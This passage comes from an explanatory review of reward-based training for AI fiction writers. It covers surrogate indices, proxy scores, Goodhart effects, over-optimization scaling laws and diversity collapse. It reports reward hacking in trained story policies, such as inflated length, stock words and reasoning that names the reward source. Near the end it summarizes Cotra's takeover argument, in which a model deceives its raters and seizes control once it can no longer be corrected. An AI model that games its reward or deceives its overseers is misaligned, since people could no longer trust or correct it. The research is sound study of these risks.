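In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) tracked how suspense or humour rises and falls through human-written stories and comedy routines. An AI model scored the predicted reader response to each segment from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to predict the next score in the sequence.

The predictions only guide generation. The writer, either GPT-5.5 or an unmodified copy of the same 27-billion-parameter model, receives the predicted score and writes six versions of the next segment. The system keeps the version whose measured response is closest to the prediction. The writer isn't trained with a reward, and the predictor learns by imitating the human sequences, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a policy were trained on this signal.

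The guidance brought the sequences of responses 12–35% closer to those of the human texts and mostly preserved coherence. Without it, the model put a punchline in nearly every segment of a comedy routine, while the comedian alternated between setups and punchlines.

Li and colleagues checked the measuring model's scores against the judgments of human readers, but didn't ask people to compare the methods overall. When the scores of two continuations differed by more than 20 points, they matched the majority view of five people in 82.5% of suspense comparisons and 72.2% of humour comparisons. Differences below 10 points were hard to distinguish from noise.

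If a developer used closeness to the predicted response as a reward, the clue would no longer lose a point for making chapter 2 quiet, provided the predictor expected a quiet chapter there. But the clue wouldn't earn more than a dull passage about the weather, which would match the prediction just as well.

### How long a text these methods have worked on

In these studies, reward training has improved fiction of up to roughly 10,000 words, a tenth of a novel. Wan and Chen reached that length with chapter rewards. Wu and colleagues reached it with LongWriter-Zero, a model trained on scores for complete outputs, and Rajendhran and colleagues found gains on requests for text of similar length. Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, and none of the studies tested whether the policy had learned to make an early sacrifice for a better ending.

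Other methods have produced longer texts. Wan and Chen's system, which required no training, wrote 100,000-word stories with about 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 11.8 for a method that used a running summary. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model on about 6,000 public-domain books to expand a prompt into a plan and then into the full text. The model is trained to predict the next word, so it can learn to plant clues where novelists did without anyone having to measure a clue's value.

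## Can early signs stand in for sales, reviews and lasting reputation?

A novel's sales take months to come in, and its reputation takes decades to form. Collecting these outcomes takes little extra work, since people buy, read and review novels anyway, but a training run can't wait years for them. The delay would matter less if early signs from a book's first days or weeks predicted the later outcomes.

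| Signal | Typical delay | What it measures | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on or giving up, chapter by chapter | Hours to days | Whether readers want to know what happens next | People who never started, or who wait for the complete book |
| First reviews | Days to weeks | Opinion just after reading | Most people who gave up, and finishers with nothing much to say |
| Sales | Weeks to a year | The decision to buy, usually before reading | Library borrowers, and people who never heard of the book |
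| Prizes | About a year | The verdict of a small jury | Ordinary readers, and books that nobody entered |
| Being read decades later | Decades | Whether people still find a reason to read it | The first readers, and books that went out of print |

Serial-fiction sites, where writers post novels a chapter at a time, give the fastest feedback, and give it on every chapter. *Data-driven Methods of Extracting Text Structure and Information Transfer* (2025) used the number of bookmarks on each chapter to measure readers' opinions of 6,580 novels from Shōsetsuka ni Narō, a large Japanese site. But the readers of a late chapter are the ones who liked the earlier chapters. Suppose 1,000 people start a novel, 400 go on to chapter 2, and 95% of the remaining readers continue after each later chapter. About 95 people reach chapter 30, so its high continuation rate reflects the opinions of less than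 a tenth of the people who tried the book.

Sales, reviews and lasting reputation can reflect different qualities. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) found that canonical and prize-listed novels tend to use less predictable language, while commercially successful books and Goodreads favourites tend to use more predictable language. A developer who used sales as an early sign of prizes might therefore train a model to use more predictable language when prize-listed novels tend to use less.

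### Learning what early signs predict

Economists have a similar problem with job training, because its effect on a person's career takes years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The surrogate index is the average late outcome among cases with the same early measures and background characteristics. Researchers estimate it from an older dataset that includes both early measures and late outcomes, then apply it to a newer experiment whose late outcomes haven't arrived yet. The difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups estimates the treatment's effect on the late outcome.

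Suppose a developer has early records for several hundred older novels, and knows what percentage of each novel's first readers would still recommend it ten years later. A regression on these novels gives

predicted percentage = −30 + 0.5 × F + 10 × S

where F is the percentage of readers who finished the book and S is the average first review out of five stars. The current policy's novels average F = 50 and S = 3.6, for a prediction of 31%. A retrained policy's novels average F = 56 and S = 3.5, for a prediction of 33%. The developer can choose the retrained policy within weeks, or use each book's prediction as its reward in GRPO.

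This is valid under three assumptions:

- Chance, or something the developer can adjust for, decides which readers get which policy's books.
- The early measures carry the whole effect. Among books with the same F and S, knowing which policy wrote a book would not help to predict its late outcome. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy.
- Early measures predict late outcomes in the same way for the new books as for the old ones. This is comparability.

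Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a lottery assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside and fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had received training there. They then applied the index to the early results from Riverside.

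| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's benefits faded, so the average effect over the first six quarters was nearly twice the nine-year average. With those six quarters of data, the index came close to the nine-year average, but with only one quarter of data it was much too low.

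The researchers had the full records, so they could also check the assumptions. Among people with the same first six quarters, being in the programme predicted only another 0.4 points of employment, which is indistinguishable from zero. Comparability did not hold exactly, since people in Riverside did about 1.1 points worse than people elsewhere with the same early records, a small but statistically clear difference. Much of the precision comes from the assumptions, because without surrogacy the same six quarters would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

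Books are a harder case than jobs. Employment in the first six quarters is already part of the nine-year employment record, covering a sixth of that period. But finishing a novel is different from admiring it ten years later, so there is less reason to expect finishing rates and first reviews to capture the whole long-term effect.

### When a writer aims at the early sign

Suppose another policy ends every chapter with someone in danger. Now 70% of readers finish, and they still give 3.6 stars that night, so the index predicts that 41% will recommend the book in ten years. But many readers soon feel manipulated by the cliffhangers, and only 25% end up recommending it.

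The prediction fails for two reasons. First, the older novels that more readers finished were also more admired later, largely because quality led to both, and getting people to finish a book by other means doesn't make it good. Second, the cliffhangers damage the book's reputation in a way that doesn't show up in finishing rates or first reviews. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates these two problems and notes that adding more early measures makes the second less likely. Adding measures can't be relied on to fix the first. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" when short-term engagement rises but long-term retention falls.

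Continued reading is especially easy to raise because people choose to read the next chapter before they know if it is any good. Fong, Gui and Yang (2024), in *Modeling Story Expectations*, had a language model write 50 possible next chapters for a story and measured their average emotional intensity. In a survey, readers were more likely to read the next chapter when this expected intensity was higher. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that a policy could keep people reading by making them expect excitement that never comes.

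Online platforms have tested whether early gains last. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared a surrogate index, which predicts long-term results from early ones, with actual two-month results at Netflix. Of the changes Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% had a significant benefit at two months. Netflix would have approved 65% of all the changes that had such a benefit. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index closely matched the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

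*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants thought that effects rarely reverse over time, but that reversals are more common in some areas, including content quality, which makes them more worrying for fiction. Facebook, for example, turned off some of its quality rules for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and pages built to carry adverts mattered most. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube ranked trashy or tabloid-style videos lower, which reduced watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but raised it after three months.

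These platforms measured activity, not regret, so they offer only indirect evidence about novels. Still, a cliffhanger with no payoff resembles clickbait, and a policy under training would find such tricks more systematically than most writers do. One workshop participant illustrated the general problem with notifications. If activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, a team can raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, but that figure then no longer predicts activity after 60 days.

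An experiment can separate a cliffhanger's effects from those of a good story. A developer could publish the same novel with and without cliffhangers, randomly assign readers to a version and ask them about it a year later. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that indices learned from experiments are better than those learned from ordinary records. However, an index needs at least as many long experiments as it has early measures. An index learned from changes to chapter endings might also mislead a developer about changes to characters.

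### Updating the prediction as readers respond

The job-training test used a fixed cut-off, but a developer can start with a rough prediction and revise it daily. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for podcast recommendations at Spotify. The researchers wanted to recommend shows that people would keep returning to, and measured success by the number of days a person listened during the 60 days after discovering a show. Waiting for that number meant having little information about new shows for two months.

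Their model learns from older shows how listening on each day relates to listening on the others. For a new show, it starts with the typical pattern and revises it as each day's data arrives, while keeping track of how uncertain it still is. With one number in place of 60, the revision would be

new estimate = (m/v + y/e) / (1/v + 1/e)

where m is the current estimate and v its variance, and y is the new evidence and e its variance. Suppose 30% of readers recommend the average novel after ten years, with a standard deviation of 10 points between novels. A new novel's first month suggests 50%, but with an error of 20 points. The estimate rises only to 34%, give or take 8.9. If evidence from the rest of the year also suggests 50%, with an independent error of 10 points, the estimate rises to 41%, give or take 6.7.

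The researchers first tested their system in simulations with real listening records from 200 shows. It did almost as well as a version given all 60 days of results immediately, which would be impossible in practice. A version that used only whether people came back the next day kept making poor recommendations, and a version that waited for complete results did no better until day 60. When the simulation replaced one of 60 available shows every day, the new system still led to less listening than the best possible choices, but the loss was less than half that of either of those two versions. Without the records of older shows, the new system did about as badly as the version that waited for complete results.

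Spotify then ran a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The existing system ranked each show by the chance that a person would try it, multiplied by the number of days they would then listen. It estimated those days only from discoveries at least 60 days old, while the new system also used the partial records from newer discoveries. The new system recommended recently released shows about as often as before, but it raised their discoveries per recommendation by nearly 30% and listening over the next 60 days by more than 50%. Across all shows, listening time per recommendation rose by more than 10% while discoveries fell slightly, so the change would have looked like a small failure if judged by discoveries alone.

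This is strong evidence that partial data can speed up learning. But Spotify's system only chose among podcasts that other people had made, whereas a policy that writes novels could change them to improve their second-day figures. Spotify also had to wait only 60 days for full results, so it already had plenty of complete records to learn from. A developer would need similar records for novels, pairing daily reading data with each book's reputation ten years later.

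### How much of success is luck

Even a perfect sales forecast would predict only popularity, which depends partly on chance. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured this by giving the same songs several chances to become hits. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, who could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

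Visible popularity made success more unequal in all eight worlds. It also made success harder to predict, since a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose independently. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

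Luck limits how well any score can predict success. Suppose quality accounts for half of the variation in novels' sales and luck for the other half, and both follow a bell curve. A judge who knew every novel's exact quality would pick the better seller of two novels only 75% of the time. Music Lab didn't measure the real proportions for books, but its researchers expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

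In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed another 12,207 people false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. An AI system rewarded for sales would therefore learn partly from chance. This noise would average out over enough books, but few developers could publish thousands of novels for each training run. It would be more efficient to collect early reactions from readers who can't see what anyone else thought, as Music Lab did with its independent group. Those reactions would predict sales less directly but depend more on the book itself.

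### Predicting success from the text

If a program could predict a book's success from its text, it could provide a reward without readers or delay. The Christian Science Monitor's *Want your novel to succeed?* describes a study that distinguished successful from unsuccessful novels with up to 84% accuracy. The study defined success partly by Project Gutenberg downloads, awards and Amazon sales. CORDIS's *Trending Science* reports a claim of 80% accuracy in *The Bestseller Code*, a book about predicting "mega-bestsellers". *Using Full-Text Content to Characterize and Identify Best Seller Books* (2022) reached 75% accuracy for books from 1895 to 1924, and concluded that high accuracy from the text alone was not feasible.

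These accuracies would be much less useful in a bookshop, where few books are bestsellers. Suppose a program correctly classifies 80% of bestsellers and 80% of other books. If half the books in a test are bestsellers, 80% of the ones it picks will be bestsellers. That figure falls to 31% if one book in ten is a bestseller, and to 2% if one in 200 is, because the program then picks far more ordinary books by mistake than it picks bestsellers.

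A program that recognizes past hits may also be relying on information that wouldn't exist for a new book. *Analyzing Social Book Reading Behavior on Goodreads* (2018) predicts Amazon bestsellers from what readers do on Goodreads, and Best Practice AI's *Researchers from Northwestern University achieved 88% accuracy predicting Amazon bestsellers* gives an accuracy of 88.7% when bestsellers and other books are equally common. This is a forecast only if the reader data comes from before each book became a bestseller. Otherwise, the program may just be detecting that many people are already reading the book.

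A book's fame can similarly affect an AI judge's score. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) puts Llama 3 70B's memorization of *A Game of Thrones* at 37%, compared with 0.4% for *A Perfectly Good Family*. If a judge scores the first book higher, its fame may be the reason. Low memorization doesn't rule this out, because a model can learn about a book's reputation from reviews. Memorization was also only 0.4% for *A Little Life*, a bestseller shortlisted for the Booker Prize. Testing on novels published after the judge was trained, as Yang and Jin did, is safer than removing names and titles.

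Reputation can also affect human ratings. *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017) used features of the text to explain 61% of the variation in Dutch readers' ratings of how literary a novel is. But *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) points out that an author's name or a novel's title can influence such ratings, so the model may have learned partly how prestigious authors write. A policy trained on its scores could imitate that style without the other qualities that earned those authors their prestige.

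The samples also leave out most of the kinds of text a policy writes. Even the unsuccessful books on Project Gutenberg found a publisher, and someone later thought them worth digitizing. They include nothing like an early rollout that forgets its main character halfway through, so a program trained on these books might give that rollout almost any score.

### When readers change

An index of ten-year reputation fitted in 2026 can use only novels published in 2016 or earlier. The new novels it scores won't reach their ten-year mark until 2036. Using the index therefore relies on the comparability assumption, in this case that early signs will predict reputation among future readers as they did among past ones.

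In the earlier example, each extra percentage point of readers who finished a book added half a point to the prediction. Suppose reading apps begin to open the next chapter automatically, so finishing becomes a weaker sign of enjoyment and each extra percentage point is now worth 0.2 points. The retrained policy's extra 6 percentage points of finishing are then worth 1.2 points instead of 3. After subtracting 1 point for its lower reviews, its advantage is 0.2 points instead of the predicted 2. If the two policies had had the same early figures, this change wouldn't have affected the comparison. Athey and colleagues' formula for the bias has the same property, so a policy that pushes an early measure far from its usual level is the most exposed to changes in what that measure means.

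Early readers may also differ from later ones. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments contain too many of a platform's most active users, and that new users keep arriving after the experiments end. On a serial-fiction site, the first people to try a novel may read several chapters every day, while its later readers might buy three books a year. A successful policy could also change readers' tastes, since a style that delighted people in its first few novels may bore them after several hundred.

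Researchers could measure how quickly an index goes out of date by fitting it to one decade's novels and testing it on the next decade's. The records are still too short to test predictions of lasting reputation. Goodreads opened in 2007, so nobody can yet compare a novel's first ratings there with its standing even twenty years later.

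## What happens when a system is trained hard against an imperfect score?

All the substitutes described so far agree only partly with readers' considered opinions. A score from one of them can still help a developer choose between two finished drafts, but training relies on it far more heavily, because the model keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score.

### Picking the best of many drafts

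The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n drafts and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose a policy writes 16 drafts of a novel, and the proxy score and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. The highest of the 16 proxy scores is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the chosen draft's expected quality is the correlation times its proxy score, so the average gain in quality is 0.5 × 1.77 = 0.88 standard deviations. Choosing by true quality would gain the full 1.77.

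The proxy makes the improvement look twice as large as it is, but the writing does get better, and selecting from more drafts improves it further. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts gains 1.62 standard deviations in quality. If errors always behaved like this, a developer could select from as many drafts as the budget allowed without making the writing worse.

Some of a scoring model's errors are much larger than a bell curve would predict. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains something that makes the model give it an extremely high score, whatever the quality of the rest. Any such draft will beat the ordinary drafts, even though on average it is no better than a draft picked at random.

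| Drafts | Gain in quality with bell-curve errors | Gain if one draft in 1,000 also gets an enormous score by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

A flaw in the score hardly matters when the system picks the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, but among 10,000 there is almost certain to be at least one flawed draft that the score overrates. The system then picks that draft, and the selection achieves nothing.

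*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper treats the score as true quality plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted texts falls back to the average of all texts as the cutoff for acceptance rises. This happens because an extremely high score nearly always comes from an extreme error on a text of ordinary quality. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, average quality keeps rising with the cutoff.

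The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones, though one result on random text was ambiguous. The models were small, and no search can cover every possible text.

Even when a judge's errors are light-tailed, stricter selection can lower quality if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe an example that fits fiction well. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad books exactly right, but for books within one standard deviation of the mean it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Accepting only books that score above 1 gives an average quality of 0.74. Raising the cutoff to 3 lowers that average to 0.34, because about 97% of the accepted books are now middling ones whose scores were inflated by random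 error.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Paying people to score every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The tasks were general instructions for GPT-3 models, so the results are not direct evidence about fiction.

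They measured the policy's movement by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here x ranges over all possible texts, P is the trained model's probability for a text, and Q is the starting model's. The divergence is 0 if the two models are identical. If the starting model opens 50% of its stories with dialogue, the trained model opens 90% with dialogue, and nothing else differs, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

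With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold model's score R followed two different curves:

- For best-of-n sampling, R = d(a − b × d).
- For reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, R = d(a − b × ln d).

The constant a measures how fast true reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The slope of the first curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 drafts, and losing the entire gain would take about 24 million drafts. The researchers proposed the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

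Larger proxy models and more training data reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits methods with no separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a policy to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

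Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though reward models seem to have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors depend on quality, so the texts a reward model overrates most are often bad.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

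√(min(ln M, K))

A developer should therefore allow more drift when there is more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the gain by about 12%. For novels, the larger number would take 4 million hours of reading instead of 400,000. The formula closely matched the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, but a 70-billion-parameter model again made the comparisons in place of people. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, not a full training run.

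### What over-optimized fiction looks like

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 35 billion parameters to write short stories, rewarding it with scores from the model that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. It wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts at every step, or about 102,000 stories in 200 steps. The reward model's score kept rising, but on EQ-Bench's creative writing test, judged by a different AI model, the story-writing model reached 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8.

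In a second run, a language model read samples of the policy's stories and described faults that the reward model seemed to encourage. The faults appeared at different points in training:

| Step | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself |
| 25 | Stories of well over 2,000 words, with extra episodes and epilogues |
| 40 | Heroes of cosmic importance, including a sheep that keeps continents from destruction |
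| 55 | Characters who deliver philosophical lectures |
| 95 | Opponents who give up their beliefs after one short speech |
| 135 | A twist revealing that the hero's harmful act secretly saved lives |

The inflated length is surprising, since Fein and colleagues had balanced their pairs for length. But 2,000 words is about 2,600 tokens, longer than any story the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues think failures outside the range of the training data cause most of the decline in their curves. Long stories may also have room for more of what the reward model scores highly, such as revelations.

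Training on other rewards also produces ornate prose and stock phrases. POLARIS wrote overwrought prose after training against an AI judge's rubric, and LongWriter-Zero learned to open with "Early morning". Baldo and colleagues found a more extreme case. When they gave 971 new prompts to a policy trained on the reward model alone, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

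### Why the stories grow alike

A small preference in the score can take over a policy's output. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence gives each text a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose 10% of a policy's stories are set in space, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than all the others. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e⁵, or about 148, and they become 94% of the output. Without the penalty, they become all of it. The reward model may be right that the space stories are slightly better, but anyone who read several stories would notice that nearly all of them were set in space.

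This loss of variety is common after training on preferences. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such training reduced variety, and one in which models without this training did better at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. *Rewarding Creativity* treats policy collapse as a standard risk of reinforcement learning for text. The loss also harms later training, since GRPO learns only from differences within a group of rollouts. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a model to mark passages where it should write more like a model that has not had preference training. GRPO then improved its results on two maths tests by about 4% and 5 percentage points more than it improved an ordinary model's. Annotators rated the model's stories more creative than the ordinary model's in 70.3% of cases.

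Preference training can also give unusual texts more influence. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) measures each text's average difference in meaning from the other responses to the same prompt, then multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the preferred text's average. Suppose readers liked five stories about a lighthouse keeper. Four involve shipwrecks and differ from one another by 0.1, while the fifth is about a tax inspection and differs from each of them by 0.5. Each shipwreck story has an average difference of (3 × 0.1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.2, and the tax story has 0.5, so a pair won by the tax story counts two and a half times as much as a pair won by a shipwreck story. Only texts that people preferred get the extra weight, so gibberish gains nothing from being unusual.

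Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight to cover novelty, surprise and quality as well as diversity. They trained models with seven and eight billion parameters on 42,058 pairs of responses to creativity tests. As expected, each version did best on the measure it was trained for. Adding the quality weight raised quality but reduced the other gains. In a human test of creativity, the version with every weight except quality beat all four baselines. That test used only sentence completion and had 320 comparisons, about 16 for each of 20 pairings of models. The researchers also noticed more unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them.

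*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which pairs the policy learns from, choosing winners that are both good and unusual. On a task with five-word keyword stories, a model trained this way used 74.6% more distinct words than one trained with ordinary DPO, while its reward-model score fell by 6.4%. It is unclear whether a reader would notice that drop, and five-word outputs are too short to show whether the method weakens plot.

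Measures of variety can also be misleading. *Diverse, not Short* controls for length so that a model can't appear more varied merely by writing less. It needed only 3,000 preference pairs, and quality rose or fell only slightly. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety in meaning because earlier methods often focused on wording. Even rewarding variety in meaning may not make plots more varied. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that stories' emotional arcs and types of opening still became uniform under training methods designed to preserve diversity. A model could pass the usual tests by telling the same story in different settings.

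*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains the underlying model on varied fiction before reinforcement learning begins. The model can then write more kinds of story, though the reward still determines which kinds it keeps producing.

### Limiting how far the policy drifts

A developer can stop training early or add a KL divergence penalty to the reward. Either method keeps the policy near texts like those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no more than early stopping would have, since the policy's true reward at any given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty.

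Limiting how far a policy drifts from its starting model can fail to stop it from exploiting rare but extreme scoring errors. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in a million texts, and the reward model gives it a million points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand texts raises its average score by about 1,000 points. If nothing else changes, its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. A bounded reward, such as the one in POLARIS, prevents this, but it can still favour bad prose.

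Tight limits on divergence also have a drawback for fiction, because a starting model that writes in clichés may need to change a lot to write well. Divergence adds up over tokens, so an average of only 0.001 per token comes to 130 over a 130,000-token novel. By comparison, choosing the best of 1,000 drafts gives a divergence of less than 6. A limit that works for short answers could therefore prevent almost any lasting change in the style of a model that writes novels.

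### Using several judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces the errors they don't share. In the example of 16 drafts, using one judge with a correlation of 0.5 gained 0.88 standard deviations of quality. Using four such judges with independent errors would gain 1.34. If all four shared half of their error variance, the gain would be 1.04, and adding more judges like them could not raise it above 1.12.

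A more cautious developer can use the lowest of the judges' scores, so that a policy can't earn a high score by exploiting the flaws of only some judges. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining reward models or scoring pessimistically reduced the damage. But taking the lowest score would not correct a bias toward AI prose that every judge shares. It would also penalize a daring book that one judge failed to understand, so the rule is safer for removing bad novels than for finding great ones.

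### Refreshing the reward model

As the policy changes, people can judge its new outputs and the developer can train a new reward model on their choices. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, the final true reward rises by

b × d × ln k

With *b* = 0.25, *d* = 8 and four stages, the rise is 2.8. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every stage and that distances add up, and the researchers expected it to fail if the stages became too short. Refreshing doesn't reduce the ordinary noise in *a*.

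Baldo and colleagues tested a cheaper kind of refresh on a policy that plays a counsellor. They added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000. Each new pair contained one reply with no known faults and one with at least one fault. The new model's accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against it, the test score again rose and then fell, and the policy mostly exploited different faults. This is weaker evidence against refreshing than it seems, because the new labels came from AI models and the old reward model rather than from people, and because they refreshed the reward model only once.

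Their main method leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties as faults appear. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 rollouts and can propose one new fault. A smaller model checks every rollout for the current list, and the reward becomes

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of faults found

With these penalties, the story-writing policy reached 62.1 on the creative writing test and finished at 60.5, against 54.8 without them. The same model, GLM 5.2, both proposed the faults and judged the test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. Two other AI judges confirmed the advantage on the counselling task, but nobody repeated that check for fiction, and no people read the stories. The method is more open-ended than Rubric Curriculum RL, whose list of criteria eventually runs out. However, it can act only on faults that have already appeared and are visible in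 a single text, so it can't detect when the policy writes the same story repeatedly.

### Keeping some readers out of training

A developer can also set aside a group of readers whose opinions never affect the reward. If these readers like the policy's stories less as the reward rises, training has gone too far. In the run without penalties, the developer could have used this check to choose the version that scored 58.9. Readers can also catch faults that AI judges share, and if each reads several stories, they can notice when the stories are too similar.

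These readers can detect a problem but don't fix it. If the developer keeps changing the training method until they approve, the system is gradually selected to please them too. Choosing among 20 versions of a policy applies far less selection pressure than training on 100,000 rollouts, and using new readers for the final test would remove it. The greater weakness is that held-out readers may be fooled by the same things as the people who supplied the training data.

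### When readers are wrong about what is good

Even a reward model that perfectly predicted every reader's verdict would reward books for how good they seem when judged. A plot twist may impress a reader at first and make no sense the next day. Gao and colleagues name this gap between people's labels and what they actually want as the main limitation of their study, since a gold model can't reveal it. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. For novels, a developer could ask readers again after a month and compare the two verdicts, though this would make feedback slow again and still rely on human judgment.

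In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains one very capable model on human feedback across many kinds of task, including writing novels. The people who score its work make predictable mistakes, and once the model understands these mistakes well enough, it can score higher by exploiting them than by being honest. Punishing the deceptions that people catch also teaches it to deceive in ways they don't catch. Cotra argues that such a model would behave well while people could still correct it, and might seize control once it could, whether to secure high scores or to pursue some other goal.

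Cotra's conclusion is conditional, as her title indicates. One possible countermeasure is better judging, such as with the assistants that Leike and colleagues proposed. Cotra also considers whether training might favour honesty because it is simpler or because the model learns it early. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who criticized describing losses as goals, challenged another step in the argument. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and need not produce a model that seeks reward. For example, a model that earns high scores with moving endings might learn to write moving endings without seeking high scores.

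Turner's objection is a reason to doubt that exploiting a score leads to seeking power. It is less reassuring about the novels, because training can push a policy towards whatever readers overrate even if the policy doesn't want a high score. The system that filled every story with the word "galactic" didn't need a plan or any understanding of people to do so.

In that run, the policy wrote out its reasoning before each story. During training on the reward model alone, the share of this reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum that supplied the prompts and votes, rose from 1% to 59%. The policy may have been using information about the forum's taste, or training may have made the name more frequent incidentally, as it did with other phrases. Removing the name from the reasoning and checking whether the stories' scores fell would help distinguish these explanations.

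## How should a small budget of human reading be spent?

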